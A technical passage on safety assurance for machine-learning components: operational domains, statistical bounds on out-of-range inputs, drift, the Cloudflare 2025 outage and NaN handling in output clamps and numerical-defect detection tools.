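An ODD describes where a component should work, and the training data determine where it has had examples to learn from. An input is in-distribution if it came from the same process as the training data, with the same kinds of scene at the same frequencies, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Strictly, the distinction concerns where an input came from. Many distributions give every possible value at least a tiny probability and so have no boundary, so testing a single input requires choosing a threshold.

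*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two domains for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone" defined by six numbers. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Of the 12,212 images in the training set, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone. The other 4,344 were typical of the training data but outside the ODD, and the team removed them before training.

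They also added artificial fog, blur and noise to copies of their test images, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The foggy copies therefore give the same results as the originals on all six range checks, although the ODD excludes fog.

Hawkins's sign detector shows the opposite mismatch. The ODD includes heavy rain, but the dataset had too few images of it, so the team added artificial ones. Real heavy rain was still unlike most of the images the model was trained on. The images also came from German roads, while the vehicle was to drive in Britain. The team removed signs that British roads do not have and checked that the cameras were comparable. But German signs usually stand to the right of the traffic and British signs to the left, and neither step addresses this difference.

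### Inputs that the model handles correctly

Engineers would most like to know whether the model will get an input right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope(*f*) = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Here Ω(*x*) is the true answer. For a brake command, "correct" would have to mean within some tolerance of the right value.

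A model's scope differs from all the other sets. If a model makes errors on 1% of new images from its training distribution, those images are in-distribution but outside its scope. Coloured static is outside both the ODD and the training distribution, but a detector that reports no stop sign in it is correct, so the static is inside the detector's scope. Scope is also specific to one model, so retraining changes it even if the ODD and the camera stay the same.

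The scope is unworkable as an assumed domain because nobody can check in service whether an input falls within it without already knowing the right answer. The model is correct on every input in its scope by definition, so the output premise needs no evidence, but the safety argument then depends entirely on the input premise.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a definition that a program could test, in which an input is in scope if the network's internal values contain the meaningful features on which its final stage relies. An image can look valid at the pixel level and produce a confident answer without activating those features. The definition uses the presence of these features as a proxy for correctness, so a safety case would need evidence that the proxy is reliable.

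### Why "between the training examples" does not work

With a single variable, it is reasonable to trust a model between the smallest and largest training values. The usual extension of this range to several variables is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes around pins on a board. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points.

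Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cited a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the 2021 paper states the theorem, a new point probably falls inside the hull once there are more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* samples, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions, that is about 10¹³ samples.

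That number is far too low, because the theorem concerns a different event. Bárány and Füredi asked when at least one of the samples is likely to lie inside the hull of the others, which happens at roughly 2^(*d*/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 dimensions. As in the birthday problem, this takes far fewer samples than it takes for one particular new sample to be likely to lie inside the hull.

A short argument gives a limit for the newcomer. Take a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each sample *xᵢ*, draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to *xᵢ*. A point *y* lies outside that smaller ball exactly when *y*·*xᵢ* < *y*·*y*. If *y* lay outside all the smaller balls, the inequality would also hold for every weighted average of the samples. But a point in the hull is such an average, so this would give *y*·*y* < *y*·*y*, which is impossible. The smaller balls therefore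 cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball and so at most 1/2^*d* of its volume, which means that with *N* samples

P(new point in the hull) ≤ *N* / 2^*d*

With 10¹³ samples in 100 dimensions, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶. A 50% chance requires at least 2⁹⁹ samples, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and the real requirement is higher. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* that the hull begins to fill the ball at around *d*^((*d*+1)/2) samples. That would be 10¹⁰¹ for 100 dimensions, although the result is exact only as the number of dimensions approaches infinity. This correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case.

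Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from three standard collections. As they used more pixels from each image, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images approached zero well before they used every pixel. They then repeated the test on the 512 numbers that a trained network uses internally to describe an image. With a million training images from the ImageNet collection, 90% of test images were inside the hull when they compared 10 of those numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Such networks often classify new images well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will perform well.

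Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and the same holds for a network's internal values. For example, the hull of two points on a circle is the straight line between them, which misses every other point on the arc. Yet those points lie between the two when measured along the circle. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 values in the last hidden layer of some small image classifiers, and found that 8 or even 4 numbers preserved the classifiers' accuracy. Most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space.

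The dispute is about how neural networks generalise, and the experiments in the reply used only small networks and two simple image collections. For a safety argument, both sides lead to the same practical result. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being in the hull did, since a point can be inside the hull but far from every example. Engineers could not specify the compressed space in advance because it exists only after training, and it would change with the next version of the model.

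In pixel space, the hull also includes images that it should exclude. For example, the average of a road photograph with a stop sign and the same view without one shows a half-transparent sign. This average is inside the hull, but no ordinary camera would record it.

### The brake network and the stop-sign detector

Engineers can write down the brake network's domain before training, as six pairs of limits and perhaps a few rules about combinations. A program can check these at run time, and an analysis can cover every value they allow. The limits alone are a sufficient domain for the claim that the command lies between 0 and 1. A claim that the command is right for the situation also needs the ODD, and the six readings do not determine whether the car is inside it. At 1 °C, the readings can be identical on wet asphalt and on black ice, or with and without a heavy trailer.

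The gap between the two kinds of domain is much wider for the stop-sign detector. Its syntactic domain is as easy to check as the brake network's. To check its semantic domain from pixels, a program would have to recognise a road, judge the rain, find the sign and work out how much of it is covered. If engineers could write exact rules for that, they would have little need for a learned detector. Dario and colleagues also point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. A second network could attempt the check, but it would need its own input premise.

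Even a perfect test on pixels could not always determine whether a situation is inside the ODD, because situations inside and outside it can produce the same image. For example, a camera facing a large poster of a road may record the same image as it would on the road. A clock, a map and a rain sensor can help check whether the time, place and rainfall are within the ODD, but no separate sensor measures how badly the next stop sign is damaged. For conditions like that, the input premise has to rest on evidence about the roads where the car will drive.

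## Evidence that inputs will stay within the assumed range

Engineers use four kinds of evidence to support the claim that inputs will stay within the assumed range: physical limits on the measured quantity, a filter that rejects out-of-range values before they reach the learned component, data from past operation, and a safety margin between normal values and the limit of the range. Each kind can fail, and engineers often combine several for one input.

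### Physical limits

A physical limit on an input holds regardless of how much data has been observed. The brake-command network's domain includes speeds of up to 70 metres per second for the car itself. If the car cannot go faster than 60, even downhill, no unusual traffic situation will take its speed outside the domain.

The limit applies to the quantity itself, though, and the network receives a sensor reading, which can fall outside the limit. A temperature sensor behind the bumper can read more than 60 °C in a traffic jam because of heat from the engine, even though the air is never that hot. A sensor with a broken wire may report its highest or lowest possible value regardless of the true temperature. Some sensors send a code such as -999 when they have no reading, and a neural network will process that number like any other.

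Limits set by the data format hold even if the sensor fails. For example, a pixel stored in eight bits cannot exceed 255. But these limits are usually much wider than the range of normal values, so the output premise has to cover more inputs.

A physical limit is also specific to a product. The 200-metre limit on the gap to the vehicle ahead might come from the range of the car's radar. If the manufacturer fits a new radar with a range of 300 metres, the domain becomes too small even though the software hasn't changed.

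### Upstream filters

If a filter rejects every gap outside 0 to 200 metres, it cannot pass such a gap to the network. The preprocessor in front of the sign detector does something similar for noisy images. The system still contains a range check, but one filter can protect many components, and engineers can test it separately.

A filter limits only the values that leave it, so a value calculated from them afterwards can still fall outside the assumed range. Suppose the car calculates closing speed from two gap readings taken a tenth of a second apart. The vehicle ahead changes lanes and the radar picks up the next one, so the gap jumps from 20 to 120 metres. Both readings pass the filter, but the calculated closing speed is -1,000 metres per second, far outside the network's limit of -70. The evidence also fails if data can reach the network by a route that bypasses the filter, such as a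 backup sensor connected later.

Filters can have gaps of their own. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called "not a number", or NaN, which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so these two filters behave differently:

```
if gap < 0 or gap > 200:       # NaN passes
    reject()

if not (0 <= gap <= 200):      # NaN does not pass
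    reject()
```

The guard in the speed routine has the first form, so a NaN would get past it. A neural network given a single NaN input will often output NaN.

### What past data can show

Suppose a team records a million inputs and uses the smallest and largest value of each feature as its limits. Working out how often later inputs will fall outside those limits requires one assumption, called exchangeability. Values are exchangeable if any reordering of them is as likely as the original. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but so are some values that depend on each other. One of their examples is two values, each 0 or 1, that differ with probability 3/4, with either order equally likely.

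Take *n* past values of one feature, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and the next value, *xₙ*₊₁. At most one of these *n* + 1 values can be larger than all the others. If the values are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being that one, and these chances add up to at most 1. Therefore

P(*xₙ*₊₁ > max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)) ≤ 1/(*n* + 1)

The two sides are equal if ties cannot occur. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) applies the same rule to every position, so the next value is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the sorted list. The shape of the distribution does not matter. However, the formula does not give how far a new maximum will lie beyond the old one.

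With *d* features there are 2*d* limits, and the chance of breaking at least one cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

P(next input breaks a limit) ≤ 2*d*/(*n* + 1)

The table applies this to a million recorded inputs and a component that receives 10 inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour.

| Component | Limits | Highest chance per input | Highest expected number per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
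| One feature, upper limit only | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036 |
| Brake-command network, 6 features | 12 | 12 in 1,000,000 | 0.43 |
| A model with 50 features | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 |

Even with a million data points, the 50-feature model could exceed its limits 3.6 times an hour. The true figure is lower if several features tend to reach their extremes in the same input.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that in aviation, a general objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, divided among about 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, allows one accident per billion hours for each condition. The model may well handle an out-of-range input correctly, so an exceedance need not cause an accident. But even if only one exceedance in a million did, 3.6 exceedances an hour would cause accidents at 3,600 times the rate allowed for one condition.

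The bound on exceedances per hour is the number of limits divided by the hours of data, whatever the sampling rate, so it falls only in proportion to the hours of data. At 10 inputs a second, a million inputs take about 28 hours to record, and 100 limits divided by 28 hours gives the same 3.6 exceedances an hour. To lower the bound to one exceedance in a billion hours, the team would need 100 billion hours of data, or about 11 million years of driving for a single car.

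These bounds are averages over all the data sets the team might have collected. A team whose recording contained few extreme inputs will have limits that are too narrow. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) presents a general bound for limits fitted to independent samples, which also gives 2*d*/(*n* + 1) here. The theory also describes the spread around the average. For 100 limits and a million samples, the chance that an input falls outside the limits is below about 1.2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which is only slightly above the average of 1 in 10,000.

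Deleting data makes more difference. Engineers often remove extreme readings as glitches before they set limits. Suppose each of the 100 limits comes from a different sample, and the team deletes those 100 samples and refits the limits. The bound then doubles to 7.2 exceedances an hour, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues' formula for discarded samples.

### The rule of three

Teams also argue from a clean record, such as a million inputs without a single exceedance. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 - *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

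(1 - *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does no harm.

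The rule applies only to limits that the team chose before looking at the data. If engineers draw the limits around a million inputs, all of those inputs lie inside by construction, so the lack of exceedances is not evidence that later inputs will too. If another million inputs, collected after the limits are set, produce no exceedance, the upper bound on the exceedance rate is 3 in a million, or about one every nine hours. That is much lower than 3.6 an hour but still far above the aviation target. Supporting a rate of one in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours without an exceedance, which a million cars each driving an hour a day would take more than eight years to accumulate.

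The medical guide also includes the question of how thorough the methods for detecting adverse effects were. Engineers should ask the same about their logs. If the recording software cuts off values at the limits or drops messages it cannot read, the log will never contain an exceedance.

Every image satisfies the pixel limits, so the stop-sign detector's team would need evidence about the roads. Suppose the detector's ODD allows up to half of a sign to be hidden, and people inspect 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs on the intended routes without finding one that is more than half hidden. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 sign in 1,000. A car that passes 20 randomly chosen stop signs a day could still meet a sign outside the ODD every 50 days on average.

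### Why frames are not separate trials

The inspectors in this example should count signs, not camera frames, because a hundred frames may all show the same sign. If a branch hides that sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next.

The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose the million inputs for the brake network come from 28 one-hour drives, and the outside temperature stays constant during each drive. The log contains a million temperature readings but only 28 independent temperatures. If the drives are exchangeable, the next drive has a 1 in 29 chance of being warmer than all the earlier ones. If it is warmer, all 36,000 of its readings exceed the old maximum. The expected number of exceedances is therefore 36,000/29, or about 1,240 an hour, compared with the 0.036 in the table for a single limit.

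The vehicle's own speed changes faster than temperature, so the same log contains more independent samples of speed than of temperature. No single sample size is right for every feature, and the safest unit for counting independent samples of the whole input is often the drive, the day or even the season.

A team can test whether its records look exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe permutation tests, which compare a property of the real data before and after random shuffling. For example, engineers could calculate the difference in average temperature between the first and second halves of the log, then shuffle the log 999 times. If no shuffled version has a difference as large as the real one, the records are evidently not exchangeable, because exchangeable records would give that result at most once in 1,000 times. Shuffling single frames would almost certainly give that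 result for temperature. The team could then shuffle whole drives to see whether those are exchangeable. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the property that the team chose to compare and does not cover next year's data.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures a classifier's reliability by the probability that it misclassifies the next random input. Each possible input is weighted by the operational profile, a probability distribution that describes how often inputs occur in service. This definition treats successive inputs as independent. Anyone who uses such a figure in a safety case for a camera that takes 10 pictures a second has to justify that assumption or choose a unit larger than one picture.

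### Drift

Drift is a change in the distribution of inputs over time. It can happen because a sensor ages, a new type of vehicle becomes common, or the manufacturer starts selling the car in a colder country. The next input then no longer comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so neither 1/(*n* + 1) nor 3/*n* is still justified.

Small shifts can matter because limits lie in the tails of a distribution. Suppose a reading follows a bell curve and exceeds its upper limit once in a million inputs. That limit lies 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If ageing raises every reading by one standard deviation, the limit is only 3.75 above the new average, and the reading exceeds it about 87 times as often. After a shift of two standard deviations, the reading exceeds the limit almost 3,000 times as often, or about once in every 340 inputs. A single reading at the new average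 would still look ordinary.

The component can also cause its inputs to drift. If engineers retrain the brake network to brake later, the car will come closer to other vehicles, and the network will receive shorter gaps and higher closing speeds than in any earlier log. The old version's braking helped to produce the inputs in those logs.

Sometimes the data differs from service conditions from the start. Dong and colleagues point out that developers may not know the future operational profile when they collect training data, so they gather a balanced set to make the model perform well on every category. For example, a balanced set of road images might contain as many snowy scenes as dry ones. That helps with training, but the proportion of snowy images doesn't indicate how often the car will meet snow. For range limits, an excess of extreme conditions at least errs on the safe side, since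 it tends to widen the observed range.

Dong and colleagues suggest correcting such data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and re-estimating the profile during operation. They also suggest adding a detector for sudden changes and updating the safety case as the estimates change. These measures reveal drift only after some inputs from the new distribution have arrived, so the safety case must also show that the system can cope with those inputs until somebody responds.

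### Deliberate attack

Past frequencies are no guide to what an attacker will send. Someone who can send an input outside the limits and benefits from it will do so as soon as they discover that it works. Ten years without such an input may only mean that nobody had found one yet. Once somebody publishes the method, the probability can go from almost 0 to 1 overnight.

The domain has to include every value an attacker can produce, or a filter has to reject the values outside it. An attacker who can stick tape on a stop sign controls a small part of the image, while one who can send messages on the car's internal network may be able to set all six of the brake network's readings. The proofs for 123 software libraries take the first approach by covering every file up to a size limit.

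A range check stops out-of-range values from an attacker as well as it stops those from a faulty sensor, provided the attacker cannot bypass it. It does not stop harmful values inside the range. If a false gap of 150 metres is within the range and keeps the car from braking, the attacker has no reason to send an out-of-range value of 900 metres.

### Safety margins

When data alone give too high a probability of exceedance, engineers often set the limits wider than the observed range. How much this helps depends on how quickly large values become rarer. For a reading that follows a bell curve, moving the limit from 4.75 to 5.7 standard deviations, a margin of 20%, reduces exceedances by a factor of about 170. Other quantities have heavier tails, and if doubling a value makes it only four times as rare, the same 20% margin reduces exceedances by less than a third. Data below the observed maximum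 can suggest which curve fits, but the team still has to assume that the curve continues above that maximum.

A margin also protects only against causes that move the value gradually. If demand for an online service varies by 10% from day to day, capacity for three times the normal demand should cover that variation, but it may not cover a jump caused by somebody changing how the system produces the demand. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed well below its limit. Ariane 5 had a different trajectory, and the value exceeded the limit on its first flight.

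### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The Cloudflare outage began when the file listing the bot detector's features exceeded its limit of 200. The company's own accounts describe the failure step by step.

Visitors' requests pass through a program called a proxy, which runs the bot detector as one of its modules. Cloudflare regenerated the feature file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

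To build the file, a program queried a database for the names and types of a table's columns. The query specified the table but not the database that contained it. This had caused no trouble, because users could see the table's description only in a database called "default". The underlying data were in another database, "r0", which users could reach indirectly but whose tables did not appear in the results of such queries. Prince acknowledges that the query relied on an old assumption that it would return only columns from "default".

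At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions so that users could also see the tables in "r0", as part of an effort to make database access safer and more reliable. The query now returned the columns from both databases, which more than doubled the number of rows. Prince does not give the exact size of the new file, but if the normal file had one row for each of its roughly 60 features, the number of rows must have more than tripled to exceed 200.

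In the newer proxy, the size check correctly produced an error. The code then called `unwrap()`, a function in the Rust programming language that extracts an operation's result, or stops the program if the operation returned an error. Visitors saw error pages from 11:28.

The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it repeatedly recovered and failed. This looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, coincidentally went down too, and this strengthened the suspicion. The team stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were normal by 17:06.

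The older proxy did not crash, but gave every request a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot Management variables* defines the score as a whole number from 1 to 99, with low scores for probable bots. According to another Cloudflare documentation page, zero means that the system did not evaluate the request. The first page includes an example rule that selects requests with a score below 30, with some exceptions. Zero is below 30, so such a rule would have blocked genuine visitors unless it also checked that the score was at least 1. The older proxy thus gave customers' rules an input outside the range that customers had reason to expect.

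A more accurate model would not have prevented the outage, because the broken assumption concerned an internally generated file and not the model's predictions. A team assessing the bot detector could easily have concentrated on the requests, which come from strangers and attackers, and trusted the feature file because it came from colleagues.

Past data would not have given much warning. Suppose every file had been within the limit for a full year, which is about 105,000 files at one every five minutes. Even if they counted as independent trials, the rule of three would only support a claim of no more than three bad files a year. But the files all came from the same query and the same database permissions, so they were not independent, and the team had in effect tested only one configuration.

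### What Cloudflare changed

Two and a half weeks later, on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, a second outage affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers had used a kill switch, which disables a rule across the network within seconds. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch successfully several times before, but never on a rule of the type "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but later code tried to read results that did not exist and raised an exception. This error had been in the code for years. The earlier successes all involved other types of rule, so they were not evidence that the switch would work safely on this one.

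Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, identifies two places where the company could have contained the November failure. The module could have fallen back on validated default values when it could not use the feature file. When the module failed, the proxy could have let requests through with a provisional classification instead of returning errors. Either measure would have limited the damage even if no one had predicted the database change.

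On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that the work was complete. If a system cannot read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no such file, each product either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. The bot detector lets traffic through. The speed routine also falls back on its last good value, but this approach suits a feature file better, because an hour-old list of features may make the detector slightly less accurate, whereas an hour-old speed is useless.

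Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. It traces both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Its new coding rules ban `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and require services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. AI reviewers check code against these rules and flag possible violations for people to examine.

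Falling back to the last good file works only if the software can detect a bad one. A file with 150 rows, half of them duplicates, would have passed the size limit of 200 and reached the model, with unknown effects on the scores. A check for duplicate names would catch that error, and gradual release might catch errors that nobody thought to check for, if they change the results enough for monitoring to detect them.

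## Outputs bounded by the design of the component

Evidence about future inputs is expensive to collect and loses its value when conditions change. Engineers can establish some bounds without it by giving the component a final step whose output stays in the stated range for any input. They then need no premise about the inputs to justify the bound, but they still need to know how the final step behaves in computer arithmetic, which differs from the arithmetic in the formula.

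### Functions with a fixed range

The last layer of a neural network usually computes a weighted sum *z*, which can be any number. Designers often pass it through one of these functions:

| Function | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 |
| Tanh | (*e*ᶻ - *e*⁻ᶻ)/(*e*ᶻ + *e*⁻ᶻ) | between -1 and 1 |
| Softmax, for several sums | exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the total of exp(*zⱼ*) over all the sums | each between 0 and 1, adding up to 1 |
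| Clamp | min(max(*z*, *a*), *b*) | from *a* to *b* |

A sigmoid suits the brake command, and tanh would suit a steering command from full left to full right. For any other range from *a* to *b*, a designer can use *a* + (*b* - *a*)σ(*z*).

Softmax turns a list of sums into scores for competing classes. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1, apart from rounding. With 43 classes of road sign, the highest score is therefore always at least 1/43, even if the image contains no road sign.

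The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1 in exact mathematics, but it can reach both in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. When *z* exceeds about 16.6, *e*⁻ᶻ is so small that 1 + *e*⁻ᶻ rounds to 1, and the result is exactly 1. When *z* is below about -88.7, *e*⁻ᶻ overflows to infinity, so 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) evaluates to 0. A designer can therefore rely on 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1 but not on 0 < *y* < 1.

Suppose the stop-sign detector computes the column of a sign as 640σ(*z*), rounded down, in an image whose columns run from 0 to 639. For a large *z*, floating-point rounding makes σ(*z*) equal to 1, so the result is 640. A program that uses this number to look up a pixel then reads beyond the edge of the image, which can cause an exception.

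### What a clamp does with NaN

The ranges in the table also leave out NaN, the "not a number" value that slipped past one of the filters on gap readings. NaN lies in no range, and a sigmoid, tanh or softmax that receives it returns it. A clamp looks like a remedy, but consider one written as two comparisons:

```
def clamp(y):
    if y < 0:        # false for NaN
        return 0
    if y > 1:        # false for NaN
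        return 1
    return y         # returns NaN
```

As in that filter, NaN passes both tests, and the last line returns it unchanged.

A clamp built from library functions may do something else. In C, the function `fmax` returns the larger of two numbers. The standard description, The Open Group's *fmax, fmaxf, fmaxl*, requires it to treat NaN as missing data and return the other argument. If `fmin` follows the same rule, the order of the two calls decides what the car does:

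- `fmin(fmax(y, 0), 1)` turns NaN into 0, which is no braking.
- `fmax(fmin(y, 1), 0)` turns NaN into 1, which is full braking.

The two lines give the same result for every ordinary number, so only a test that includes NaN can reveal the difference. Microchip's *Clamping (Limit) Functions* describes another variant in hardware, a microcontroller clamp instruction that ignores both limits if its input is NaN.

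Programmers disagree about what a clamp should do. In the forum thread *Std::num::Float trait*, one programmer wanted it to return NaN, because anything else hides an error. Another objected that the name "clamp" sounds like a guarantee that the result is in the interval. Both complaints are justified for a safety argument, because returning NaN breaks the bound, while returning a limit keeps the bound but sends the brakes a command that the component did not compute.

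In October 2020, a driverless race car built by the team SIT Acronis Autonomous left the starting line and drove straight into a wall after a failure of this kind. According to a team engineer quoted in The Drive's *Why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall*, the steering signal had become NaN during an earlier lap with a human driver. The steering then locked at its maximum to the right, while the acceleration command worked normally. Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off* reports that the car read the converted NaN as a normal but very large number. Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020) adds that the team had never seen this in testing. A range check on the final angle would not have detected the fault, because full right is a permitted steering position.

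NaN can also disappear between two processors. A user of the PX4 drone autopilot reported in *NANs not passing to mixer on PX4IO on actuator_controls_0* that the software expects NaN on a motor channel as the signal to disarm it, but the NaN reached the output processor as 0.0. That processor translated 0.0 into a pulse of 1,500 microseconds, halfway between the limits of 1,000 and 2,000.

The safest place to catch NaN is therefore before any clamp or conversion, by testing that *y* is in range (0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1) rather than testing that it is out of range. A team that wants to leave out this guard has to show that NaN cannot arise.

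### How NaN and infinity arise

Ada raised an exception on Ariane 5 when a number did not fit. Floating-point arithmetic normally returns a special value and carries on.

Overflow is one source of NaN. The largest value in the 16-bit format called half precision is 65,504, so 300 × 300 gives infinity. Infinity minus infinity and infinity times zero are both NaN. Softmax is particularly prone to overflow because it takes exponentials, and *e*¹² is already about 163,000. Two equal sums of 12 should each receive a score of 1/2, but a direct calculation gives ∞/∞, which is NaN. Libraries usually prevent this overflow by first subtracting the largest sum from all of them, which leaves the exact result unchanged, but this does not help if one of the sums is already infinite.

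Long sums can also overflow. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a sum of products will most likely overflow if it is accumulated in a format with no more range than that of the numbers being multiplied.

Division by zero gives infinity, or NaN if the numerator is zero too. Suppose the stop-sign detector standardises each image by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If something covers the lens, every pixel is 0, the standard deviation is 0, and every standardised pixel is 0/0. The network then receives only NaN, even though every pixel was within its limits. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this.

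Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a real program in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) that applies softmax to two sums and then takes logarithms to calculate its training error. They found weights and an input that make the sums 100.9 and -100.9. The second softmax output should be about 10⁻⁸⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the program stores 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which the program multiplies by a label of 0, and the error becomes NaN. The network classified the input correctly, but its confidence was so high that the error calculation failed.

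Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which make such faults harder to notice. In *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2025), Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues studied 397 numerical bugs from public bug reports. They point out that GPUs lack the exception flags that ordinary processors set, so developers must add their own tests for NaN and infinity. Bugs involving these values made up 12.1% of the total. Of all the bugs studied, 45.1% produced wrong results and 45.6% produced error messages.

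A NaN may not reach the output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If a programmer writes it as "return *z* if *z* > 0, otherwise 0", it also replaces NaN with 0. The remaining layers then calculate with an ordinary number, so a test for NaN at the output does not detect the problem.

### Ruling out NaN in the brake network

For a small network, an engineer can rule out NaN by hand. Suppose the brake network has three layers, each computing weighted sums, with ReLU between them and a sigmoid at the end. For simplicity, the sums have no added constants, and the absolute values of the weights in each sum total at most 10. The input limits set earlier keep every reading between −200 and 200. The first layer's sums are then at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 in absolute value. ReLU never increases a number's absolute value, so the second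 layer's sums are at most 20,000 in absolute value and the third layer's at most 200,000.

In 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, none of these sums can overflow. The only division is in the sigmoid, whose denominator is at least 1. No NaN can arise, and the command lies between 0 and 1. In half precision, the same argument fails at the third layer because 200,000 exceeds the largest number, 65,504.

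This argument again depends on the input limits, but only to exclude NaN, infinity and extremely large readings. One check on the six readings is enough, and the output check can be removed.

### Programs that search for numerical defects

Larger networks need automated analysis. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes the first attempt to analyse network designs for such bugs before training. Its tool, DEBAR, calculates an interval for each quantity from the intervals of the quantities it depends on. It warns if, for example, a divisor's interval contains 0.

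Simple intervals cause false alarms because they ignore relations between quantities. One example computes rectangles from a centre *c* and an offset *o*, with sides at *c* - *o* and *c* + *o*, and divides by the area. If *c* lies between -1 and 1 and *o* between 1 and 2, the width 2*o* is at least 2 and the area at least 4. Interval arithmetic puts the left side between -3 and 0 and the right side between 0 and 3. It therefore allows a width of 0, and so a division by zero, which could happen only if the two sides used different values of *c*. DEBAR tracks simple linear relations, so *c* cancels out. It found all the known bugs in 9 test designs without a false alarm, but on 48 larger designs only 299 of its 529 warnings were real.

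RANUM, a tool by Li and colleagues, can handle the changing calculation graphs that programs in the machine learning library PyTorch produce, which DEBAR could not. It found all 79 known defects in a collection of 63 designs, while DEBAR found 48. It also constructs inputs that trigger a defect and suggests a fix, usually a limit on some value. It found a fix for all 79 defects when it could limit both weights and inputs, but for only 37 when it could limit inputs alone. A range check on the inputs may therefore not be enough to exclude NaN in a design whose weights are still unknown.

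Both tools start from assumed ranges. For a common image classifier, Li and colleagues assume pixel values from 0 to 1 and weights from -1 to 1. The pixel range follows from the image format, but the weight range is only typical of well-trained models. After training, a team can replace the weight range with the actual weights.

More recent work also covers errors that produce no NaN. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025), by Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, presents the Soft Assertion Fuzzer, which uses small trained models to determine whether to raise or lower a value to provoke a failure. It covers 61 functions and found the same 79 defects plus 13 previously unknown ones in 15 public applications. In one case, a numerical error made a brain-scan model output "no tumor" when the correct output was "tumor".

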